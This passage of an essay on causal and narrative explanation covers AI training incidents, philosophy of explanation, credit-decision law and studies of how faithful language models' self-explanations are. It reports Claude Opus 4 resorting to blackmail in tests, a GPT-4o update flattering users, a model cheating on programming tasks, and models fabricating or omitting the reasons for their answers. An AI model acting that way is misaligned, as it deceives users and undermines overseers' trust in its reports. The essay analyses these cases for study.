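| These examples strengthened the habit in GPT-5.5. | It used the words more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy setting. | Inferred |

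OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the reward, which would directly test the second and third rows. A much easier test would help with the first row. Answers with goblins may be more playful in other ways, so one could replace only the word "goblin" with a plainer one and see whether the score drops.

The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, so it had to add an instruction to its programming tool Codex to reduce mentions of goblins. This is what one would expect if the training process caused the behaviour, and it shows why knowing the weights of GPT-5.4 would not have been enough.

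The case also meets Farrell's condition for a narrative explanation. A reward for playful answers does not usually lead a programming tool to mention goblins. To understand how it happened, one needs to know which words the reward favoured and how the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting.

### Whether the habit could have spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since run a controlled test of that last step on other models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models to mention goblins, keeping the training examples the same and changing only the system prompt. They then measured how often the word appeared with the training prompt and with others. The full experiment covered four habits and 15 prompts, using 120 trained models.

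When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit spread widely to other prompts. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and in 39.4% with others. When the training prompt asked for a playful mentor, a persona similar to Nerdy, the habit hardly spread, and the rate was 61.9 points higher with that prompt than with others. This result seems to count against OpenAI's explanation. However, when Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the habit without any system prompt and then again with one of three special prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

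OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position. GPT-5.4 came after models that already used these words, and if some of their answers were among its training examples, the Nerdy reward would have strengthened an existing habit. Reusing old answers would then matter more than it appears to in OpenAI's account. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by example and not by reward. In a separate experiment with rewards, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. It cheated in 49.8% of answers with the training prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating.

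Other habits have spread less freely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares a model that became broadly immoral after learning to write insecure code with Anthropic's model trained on flawed tasks, which misbehaved mainly when it expected a grade. So a narrator can't assume a habit will spread just because a similar one did. OpenAI's evidence makes the Nerdy reward a very likely source of the goblins, but it is less certain how they reached everyone else.

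### Accounts with weaker evidence

An earlier account from OpenAI has less evidence for each causal link. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

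OpenAI went back to the previous version, whose answers it describes as more balanced. That comparison supports the claim that the update as a whole made the difference, but it does not show which of the changes mattered. OpenAI calls its account of that an "early assessment". If the changes did harm only in combination, testing them separately could not have revealed the problem. Three changes give eight possible combinations to train and compare, and each further change doubles the number.

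Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much different pressures in reinforcement learning contribute to making a trait more common. These measurements could narrow down the combinations worth testing.

Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic first suspected the later stages of training when Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests. The company now believes the behaviour came from internet texts that portray AI as evil and intent on its own survival. It got the best results by teaching the model why such behaviour is wrong, and says newer models no longer resort to blackmail. But, as with the repaired runs, this remedy might have worked whatever the cause. A direct test would be to train one model with those texts and another without them, then give both the blackmail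 test.

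## Where the account begins and what it leaves out

OpenAI's account of the goblins begins with a reward for playful answers. It could have begun earlier, with the decision to offer a Nerdy personality or with the texts from which the model learned the word "goblin". Each of these had its own causes, so the account has no natural starting point. A full account would also be too long to use. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* mentions a story about a fatal car accident that psychologists use in experiments. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but it contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. Anyone who explains an event has to choose where to start and which causes to mention, and that choice may seem arbitrary.

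### Danto's argument

Danto thought that it partly was. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about every event as it happens and writes it down. When rebels in Prague threw several officials out of a window in 1618, the chronicler could have described this in perfect detail but could not have written "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody yet knew how long the war would last. Danto called sentences like that one, which historians can't do without, narrative sentences. Roth's sentence about Reagan's film is another example.

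*What did Danto show?* quotes the passages in which Danto draws his conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The significance of an event depends partly on what happens later.
2. A complete description would place the event in all the right stories, including those that are still going on.
3. Nobody knows the future, so nobody can give a complete description.
4. People therefore have to organise events into stories themselves, and this involves "an element of sheer arbitrariness".

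The paper accepts that some explanations become available only later, but denies that this sets history apart from science. When a population of animals splits in two, no biologist can tell whether a new species has begun to form, because that depends on many later generations. In other cases, the facts are already settled but people lack the concept. Old astronomical photographs turned out to show black holes, which the people who first looked at them had no concept of. Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831 and did not notice the marks glaciers had left all around him.

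The paper also argues that Danto's cases need no special theory of explanation, because an ordinary causal theory can identify the events in Prague as the war's cause once the war is over. It concludes that the cases have negligible practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait.

This is convincing about science, but it has at least one practical consequence. If nobody can tell which log entries will matter, someone has to keep the routine ones too. A credit bureau that deleted them every week would have destroyed the entries where the story of the merged file begins.

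The reply is weaker on arbitrariness. It points out that causal theories can allow for different descriptions of an event through the choice of variables and contrast cases, but that helps only if there is a good way to choose the contrast.

### What a contrast case settles

The philosopher Peter Lipton called his rule for using contrast cases the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because it had faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the air. Someone who asks why it exploded when most shuttles don't wants to hear about the seals, since every launch takes place in oxygen.

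The condition also explains an example by the philosopher N. R. Hanson, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* quotes. After a fatal carriage accident, a physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the bend. They can all be right because they compare the accident with different things. The barrister compares it with a case in which a careful driver had the same brake, and the carriage-builder with one in which the same driver had a working brake.

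A contrast case therefore removes much of the arbitrariness, but someone still has to choose the contrast. In the Tempe crash, a comparison with an attentive operator leads to the phone, and a comparison with an unmodified Volvo leads to the disabled automatic braking. The condition also doesn't determine where the account starts. Some earlier event made the shuttle's seals faulty. If nothing similar happened before the safe launches, that event also meets the condition, and the event before it may too.

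Irrelevant contrasts can also sway people's judgments about causes. Beller and Bender (2015), in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, asked people to judge the causal roles of two things that contributed equally to a physical event. They added a formally irrelevant contrast situation that drew attention to one of the two. This changed people's judgments, especially when they had to pick one cause instead of using a rating scale.

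So the person who wants the explanation, not the organisation that provides it, should choose the contrast. Once she has chosen, whether an answer is correct is no longer a matter of taste. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward makes the same point about causal questions in general. People's interests determine which question they ask, but the answer can still be objectively right or wrong.

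### From a list of causes to an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller argues that explaining causes to someone takes more than finding them. The choice of causes and how to convey them depends on what that person already knows and wants to know. An adult can explain to a child why a ball stops bouncing without going back to the Big Bang. Similarly, an attribution graph with tens of thousands of links is no explanation to most people until someone has chosen a few of them.

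Miller adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's distinction between two ways a cause can be left out of an explanation. A person discounts a possible cause when evidence for another makes it less likely that the first played any part. She backgrounds a cause when she still believes in it but doesn't mention it because it isn't relevant to the question. Suppose a delivery robot stops in the road, and an engineer suspects its camera. If she finds that the battery was empty, she discounts the camera. She also knows that the robot was in the road only because it had an order to deliver, but she backgrounds the order. A short account can be true even if it backgrounds nearly every cause, but it misleads readers who assume that the omitted causes have been ruled out.

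### Which links people choose

David Lewis refused to theorise about how people single out one cause among many, which he called "invidious discrimination". Psychologists have since found patterns in how people do this.

When people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they tend to undo unusual events. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version he has taken an unusual route home, and in another he has left work early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only" as a member of his family might, and they tended to undo whichever of his choices was unusual. When they answered as the teenager's family instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done.

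People also prefer explanations that cite human actions. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people usually prefer the more recent cause in a chain of physical events, but trace the outcome back to the earlier cause if it is a human action. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains with bad endings, such as a forest fire. People judged voluntary actions to be better explanations than physical causes. Differences in how much each cause raised the probability of the outcome mostly failed to predict this preference, but people's beliefs about how far society could control each kind of cause did account for it.

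Breaking a rule makes an action stand out further. In another study, only assistants may take pens from a cupboard, but a professor and an assistant each take one, and none are left. Participants gave the professor's action a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's. Hilton suggests that people in such studies understand "cause" to mean "responsible".

How common a cause is matters too, but the effect depends on how the causes combine. If an outcome needs two causes, people pick the rarer one. If either would have been enough, they pick the more common one. Woodward discusses a formula by Thomas Icard and colleagues that reproduces both patterns:

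strength = (probability that the cause is absent × its necessity) + (probability that it is present × its sufficiency)

Necessity here is the probability that the outcome would disappear if someone removed the cause. Sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would occur if someone introduced the cause. Suppose, for example, that one cause is present 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that both are present on this occasion.

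| | Common cause | Rare cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| Either enough | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |

One explanation is that people pick the cause that would be most useful to change. If dry leaves are everywhere, someone who wants a fire needs a match. If two diseases are both fatal, doctors prevent more deaths by fighting the more common one. Woodward finds that this explanation fits many but not all of the results. In one experiment, a ball went through a gate only if two other balls both got past their barriers. When both of those balls were blocked, the formula predicted that people would blame the barrier that usually blocked its ball, but they chose each barrier half the time.

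These habits do not seem to affect cases of pre-emption. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, people consider Suzy's throw the cause, however often each of them throws rocks. So the habits influence which of several real causes people mention, but need not distort their judgment of whether something was a cause.

A reader who traces the causes of an automated decision back to the nearest human action may stop there, even if other people made more important decisions earlier, and end up with a poor account. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the reader would stop at the operator's phone use and might never reach Uber's decision to put only one operator in the car.

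### How people explain a self-driving car

When no human action is in sight, people may describe the machine's behaviour in terms of purposes. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied this in two stages. First, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic and wrote about the behaviour of a blue car. Half of them read that it was a self-driving car, and the others only that it was a car. Participants responded to four instructions:

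1. Describe what the car did.
2. Explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal.
3. Explain how the situation influenced it.
4. Describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

Another 382 people rated the answers to the last three instructions, 986 texts in all. Each person rated 13 texts about one animation, and each text had five to seven raters. The researchers averaged the ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed a text was into a single measure of quality.

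In one animation, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. A text saying that the car aimed to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5. One that cited the influence of the pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. One that described what the car could have done if there were no pedestrians scored 4.33. Across all the animations, texts about goals and texts about influences did significantly better than texts about hypothetical changes, though the estimated advantages were only 0.09 and 0.10.

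References to the car's goals or intentions predicted quality and trust better than any other feature that raters noticed in a text. Even when people only had to describe the car's actions, 38% of their answers contained phrases such as "in order to". It made no detectable difference whether the writer thought a person or a computer was driving.

Texts about influences scored just as well as texts about purposes, so the result does not show that explanations by purpose are better than causal ones. The comparison with the fourth instruction is also a little unfair, since that instruction did not ask for an explanation. In earlier research on a program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, people were more satisfied with statements about what would have changed the program's judgment. All the raters answered questions about a "self-driving car", so the experiment tested how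 people write about human and computer drivers. It did not test whether readers accept purposes more easily for one than the other.

The ratings also can't show whether the explanations were true, because the scenes were animations with no driving software to explain. With a real car, "it stopped to protect the pedestrians" is a causal explanation only if the software detected the pedestrians and stopped for that reason. An account that starts with a goal should therefore identify the part of the software that represents that goal, such as a planned destination.

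### The purpose sets the starting point

What people want to do with an account is a better guide to where it should start than their preferences are. Sandra Wachter and colleagues distinguish three purposes of explaining an automated decision to the person affected: helping them understand it, letting them contest it, and showing them what could change the result next time.

The case behind the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) involves all three. A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The table shows where an account for her could begin.

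| What CK wants | Where to start | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the refusal | The data in the assessment | How the agency obtained data that are correct |
| To contest it | The origin of any data or rule that may be wrong | Data and rules that nobody disputes |
| To get a contract next time | Her present circumstances | Past errors that someone has already corrected |

Farrell's first relevant cause depends on the question, so it differs in each row. None of these starting points is arbitrary once we know the purpose.

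Advice for next time also needs causal knowledge, but about the future. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a change in one feature often changes another. In an invented example, a lender gives applicants one point for every 1,000 dollars of yearly income and two points for every year in their job, and requires 50 points for a loan. One applicant earns 41,000 dollars and has been in her job for two years, so she has 45 points. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned 5,000 dollars more.

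If she finds a new job that pays 5,000 more, she loses her four points for length of employment and has only 46. If she stays for another year and gets a raise of 3,000, she reaches 44 + 6 = 50. The lender correctly described the effect of changing one number while everything else stayed the same, but she needs to know what would happen if she took a particular step.

Barocas and colleagues also warn that a company that chooses which facts to disclose gains power over the person it informs. It can select facts that serve its own interests, or make well-meant but wrong guesses about what she wants. To avoid guessing, it would have to find out more about her life, which would intrude on her privacy.

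### Letting people find their own path

One way around this is to let readers choose for themselves. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2019), in *The difference between Explainable and Explaining*, propose that the reader of an explanation should also be its narrator. The organisation arranges the available facts in an "explanatory space", and the reader moves through it until she knows enough. She can see the data and rules behind the decision, look up unfamiliar terms, and check where each item came from.

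In one example, a 14-year-old Italian boy called Marco uses WhatsApp. His father, Giulio, asks an automated system to remove Marco's account, and the system rejects the request. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, young people can consent to online services by themselves from the age of 16, but countries may set a lower age, and Italy has set it at 14. Giulio could start with the rejection, find the rule that the system applied, and ask why the limit was 14 rather than 16, which would lead him to the Italian decree. A lawyer who already knew the decree could skip it and check whether the system had Marco's correct age.

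The proposal suits people who want to contest a decision, because they can trace every item to its source. But it requires more work from readers, who may not know where to look. Sovrano and colleagues had not tested whether people could use it. They also treat the reader's satisfaction as the only reasonable measure of success, although a reader can be satisfied with a path that misses a false entry in her file.

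Their system's main limit is that it accepts only data and processes that are already explainable, and it does not work with deep neural networks. In Marco's case, people had written the rules and the program could list the ones it had used. A neural network has no such list, and researchers can reconstruct only parts of its computation. Even so, much of a decision's history lies outside the network. Whatever kind of model calculated the score, a lender could let applicants explore where their data came from, when someone last changed it and what cutoff applied.

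### What the law requires

In CK's case, the Court of Justice clarified what people can demand under the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data. But the result it gave her suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had led to the refusal.

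The court ruled that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the result behind the refusal differed from the result the agency gave her, the agency must explain how it reached the one behind the refusal. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

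This is a duty to explain a procedure. According to the court, its main purpose is to help people exercise their right to contest the decision, but a person who wants to contest false data may also need the history of that data. She has to seek that through other parts of the same law. Article 15 also gives her access to the data and to any available information about the source of data she did not supply, and Article 16 lets her have errors corrected. She can gather the parts of a narrative this way, but nobody is required to assemble them for her.

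Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right for people seriously affected by some decisions in which a person uses the output of an AI system. They can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not expressly include the history of the data. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of creditworthiness, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use the right will need to check the current timetable.

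Under American credit law, as Barocas and colleagues quoted it in 2019, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, usually no more than four. These must be the actual reasons, but the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The official commentary suggests two ways to select the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender awards points as follows (again, the figures are invented):

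| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 22 | 24 |

When a lender explains why it rejected a loan applicant, the law lets it choose whether to compare her with people who just passed or with all applicants. Compared with people who just passed, she is 5 points short on income and 12 on employment, so the explanation lists employment first. Income comes first if the lender compares her with all applicants, because she is then 20 points short on income and 14 on employment.

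A notice that cites too much debt would be accurate even if the debt belonged to someone else. A separate American rule requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a copy and dispute mistakes. She may then find out how the debt got onto her file, but she has to ask the bureau, because the lender may not know.

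## Telling a true account from a persuasive one

Suppose the applicant asks the bureau how the debt got onto her file, and it sends her a clear and complete story. She still has to judge whether the story is true, and how well it reads is a poor guide, because a story can satisfy people without explaining why anything happened.

### The statue of Mitys

Velleman illustrates this with an example from Aristotle. A man murdered Mitys. Later, at a public spectacle in Argos, a statue of Mitys fell on the murderer and killed him. Unless an avenging spirit pushed the statue, the murder had nothing to do with its fall, but the two events still make a good story.

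Velleman's explanation is that they complete an emotional pattern. The murder arouses the audience's indignation, and the murderer's death gratifies it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If stories give people a special kind of understanding, it must come from whatever makes them stories.
2. Causal links can't be what makes them stories. The story of Mitys works without one between its two main events. Besides, causes and effects go on forever, whereas a story ends.
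3. A series of events becomes a story when it arouses an emotion in the audience and brings it to a resolution.
4. So the special understanding is emotional. At the end, people know how they feel about the events as a whole, but they may not know why the events happened.

Some emotions suit the beginning of a story and others suit the end. Fear can begin a story because danger can frighten a person who felt nothing a moment earlier, and the fear makes her act until the danger has passed. Grief can end one because it depends on an earlier attachment and doesn't push anyone towards a next step.

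Velleman accepts that stories are full of causes and calls the idea of a plot without them absurd, so his view is compatible with a causal account of narrative explanation. The causes explain the outcome, while the emotional resolution gives people the feeling of having understood it. People sensibly tend to believe whichever account better explains how something came about, but if they mistake a resolved feeling for an explanation, they will believe a story for no good reason. Velleman suspects that most readers find the story of Mitys more credible than such a coincidence deserves, though he admits that they may just like to see murderers punished. He warns philosophers of law not to celebrate storytelling in court too quickly.

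The same thing could happen with a credit decision. A language model could easily write this about the woman with the merged file, who owed only 4,000 euros: "Her debts had been growing, and the lender stopped her before she took on a loan she could not repay." The story has a danger and a rescue, and it feels complete.

### The same evidence in a different order

Velleman offers no experiments, but the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had already tested whether story form affects verdicts. In their earlier interviews, jurors who reached different verdicts had put together different stories from the same evidence. The interviews did not show that the stories influenced the verdicts, because a juror could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

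Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, therefore varied how easily people could construct each side's story. They played 130 students a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences followed either the order of the events (story order) or the order in which witnesses had presented them at the trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows how many chose murder.

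| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same evidence, but the share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78% depending on the order in which they heard it. When both sides used the same order, the share was close to 60%, whichever order it was. The large differences appeared when only one side's evidence was arranged as a story. A person who challenges an automated decision is often in the weaker position, because the company has the logs and can arrange them in order, while she has a letter and a few documents.

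Story order can also help people judge well. *Diverging Decisions* describes a study in which mock jurors' decisions fitted the evidence better when researchers presented it as a chronological narrative than when they sorted it by legal issue. An explanation can therefore still use a story, as long as it sets out the competing account just as carefully.

According to Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, jurors accept a story based on its coverage (how much of the evidence it accounts for) and its coherence (whether it is consistent, plausible and complete). If a second story is also coherent, jurors should become less sure of the first. The earlier experiment fits this prediction poorly, because students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the others.

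An invented account can easily meet these standards better than an honest one, because an honest narrator sometimes has to leave a gap. Coverage also fails to separate two stories when both explain the same evidence. At Simpson's trial in 1995, the prosecution argued that blood on his socks and car came from the murders, and the defence argued that police had planted it. To choose between these stories, a juror needed evidence that fitted only one, such as records of who had handled each item and when.

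### Whether coherence counts as evidence

Scientists who distrust a coherent account with little evidence behind it call it a "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about things like how the leopard got his spots. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this charge in the late 1970s against evolutionary explanations of modern human behaviour. Henry Gee, who writes about fossils, goes further. He thinks fossils are so scarce that any story linking them as causes and effects only reflects the narrator's prejudices.

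*In defence of story-telling* (Currie and Sterelny, 2017) replies that speculation is harmful only when it is idle, meaning it doesn't help anyone look for new evidence. Its main example is a hoard of 78 medieval chessmen, mostly of walrus ivory, found on the Scottish island of Lewis. The writer Nancy Marie Brown proposes that an Icelandic craftswoman, Margret the Adroit, carved them in the early 13th century. No document connects Margret with the chessmen. But a saga mentions her, few people at the time could carve ivory that well, Iceland traded in walrus ivory from Greenland, and the local bishop spent money on art.

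Currie and Sterelny conclude that coherence means much more than a lack of contradictions. Brown's story has to fit what historians know about trade, skills, politics and religion in the medieval North Atlantic. Few stories would, so producing one that does is an achievement. They admit that Brown's story is far from certain, but researchers could test it by comparing the chemistry of the chessmen with that of other ivory that Margret may have carved.

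Farrell agrees that it is hard to construct a consistent account of a complicated event, but she is not persuaded that doing so counts in the story's favour. In her view, consistency only makes a story worth considering. She thinks a good account impresses people because its events make the outcome more probable.

The two sides partly mean different things by coherence. Freedom from contradiction is as weak as Farrell says. Agreement with many independent facts can be strong evidence, but only if the story could have failed to agree with them. Suppose an account has a probability of 0.1 at the start, and that five independent facts could each contradict it. A true account fits all five. A false one has an even chance of fitting each, so it fits all five with a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If the account does fit them all, then

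Pr(true | fits all five) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/32) ≈ 0.78

If the narrator knew the five facts beforehand and kept revising the story until it fitted, a false account would fit as surely as a true one, and the probability would stay at 0.1. A language model can write a coherent story around almost any list of facts in seconds, so the story's agreement with that list is very weak evidence that it is true. Agreement with a fact that was not on the list is stronger evidence. For the same reason, we would learn more from a chemical test of the chessmen than from another look at the sagas.

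Jacovi and colleagues also use the word "coherent", but for a reader's picture of an AI system that no further observation contradicts. They don't require the picture to be correct as well, because people accept each other's explanations every day without a guarantee that they are correct, and because an account of a large model probably can't be both completely faithful and readable. They expect readers to revise their picture whenever they meet a contradiction, and leave it to society or regulators to decide how long to keep looking for one.

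This is a better standard than a reader's satisfaction because it tests her beliefs on new cases. But the engineer who wrongly believes the radar stopped the car would also meet it, and an applicant who made the same kind of mistake would try to correct the wrong thing.

### What language models write about their own reasoning

When the system is a language model, people can ask it why it gave an answer, and it will nearly always produce a sensible reply.

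Lindsey and colleagues compared such replies with traces of what had happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The trace instead showed two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to do addition in a separate way.

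In another test, the same model's stated reason was correct. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain below the ribs, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model before it wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the main alternative diagnosis, gallbladder trouble. The explanations in the two tests were equally convincing, and only the traces and the intervention showed which was true.

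Anthropic describes a case in which a user gave Claude a hard math problem with an incorrect hint, and Claude made up plausible steps that led to the answer the hint suggested.

Tracing each answer takes a lot of work, so researchers usually test faithfulness from the outside. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

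One way to test a model's account is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as the user's own opinion. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 total runs. In these cases, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In a similar test from 2025, which Young cites, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

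A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only hints that worked, so a model that mentioned every hint it saw would get a perfect score.

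Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, avoid that problem by also counting causes that made no difference. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that he wants to be helpful. If someone inserts the word "secretly", the model may switch to the answer that he wants to take credit. Its explanation should mention the inserted word if it changed the answer, and only then. The score is the correlation between the two:

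correlation = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of cases where the word changed the answer and the model's explanation included it, *b* the number where the word changed the answer but the explanation left it out, *c* the number where the explanation included the word but it didn't change the answer, and *d* the number of remaining cases. If *a* and *d* are each 40 and *b* and *c* are each 10, the correlation is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6.

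Two small models' faithfulness scores rose from near 0 to as high as 0.664 after Cheah and colleagues rewarded them for faithful explanations. The researchers also trained versions of the models only to predict which words would change their answers. These versions predicted well, with correlations above 0.66, but still did poorly at mentioning the same words when they explained an answer. Omissions are therefore hard to interpret, because a model can have information about what influenced it and leave that out of its explanation.

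Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Other language models saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

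gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model, but between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which showed that the principle had not decided the matter.

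The gain supports Mayne and colleagues' favorable view of these explanations as far as prediction goes, but it is weaker evidence that a model can report how it reached its answer. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. It fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons an outsider could have supplied, and only a few points from information specific to the model.

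An explanation can also name a change that would have led to a different answer, which anyone can then try. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size was associated with a success rate 12 percentage points higher at naming such changes. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend in the commercial models.

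Other work suggests caution about all such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a mismatch may be due to chance. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change of wording altered what models wrote about their own state, although the state had not changed. It seems best to treat a model's account of itself as a hypothesis. The account often points to a factor worth testing, but the test has to be independent of the account.

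### True links in a false whole

An account can fail to explain a decision even if every link in it is true. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a barrier. Its main sensor develops a fault, the software switches to a backup sensor, the backup detects the barrier, and the car brakes. The software switched only because of the fault, and after the switch, the car braked only because the backup detected the barrier. But the fault does not explain why the car braked, because without it the main sensor would have detected the barrier and the car would still have braked.

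Philosophers say that causal dependence is not transitive. One event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third.

Calculating probabilities link by link can hide the problem. Suppose the car brakes in 99 out of 100 such approaches when it uses the main sensor, and in 97 when it uses the backup. The fault then lowered the probability of braking from 0.99 to 0.97. Both links still look strong, because the fault is certain to cause a switch and the car brakes with a probability of 0.97 after a switch.

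Halpern's definition of an actual cause doesn't reliably catch this either. It allows an investigator to hold the main sensor at its actual value, no signal, while removing the fault. The backup then stays off too and the car doesn't brake, so the fault counts as a cause of the braking. The equations have the same form as those for the camera-first brakes, where the camera's report kept the radar's signal from having any effect. The two accounts differ in where they begin. The camera account begins with an obstacle, without which the car would not have braked, while the backup account begins with a fault, without which the car would have braked anyway.

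Farrell's way of constructing a narrative offers some protection because the narrator starts from a causal relation between the first event and the last, and only then fills in the middle. The narrator still has to test that relation in the actual circumstances, because Farrell's general criterion for a cause requires only that it would make a difference in some circumstances. The fault meets that criterion because it would have made a difference if the main sensor had been about to miss the barrier.

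A language model's written reasoning can fail in the same way. Each sentence may follow from the one before, but the model might have given the same answer without any of them. Young cites experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task.

The fault does explain other things, such as why the backup and not the main sensor braked the car. It could also explain a collision, if the backup was slower.

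### One account put to the test

Suppose that the car did hit the barrier. It came round a bend on a wet road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the barrier came into view 12 metres ahead. The manufacturer says that a cable to the main sensor had come loose, that the software switched to the backup, and that the backup applied the brakes too late. An investigator wants to know whether this is true. (All the figures are invented.)

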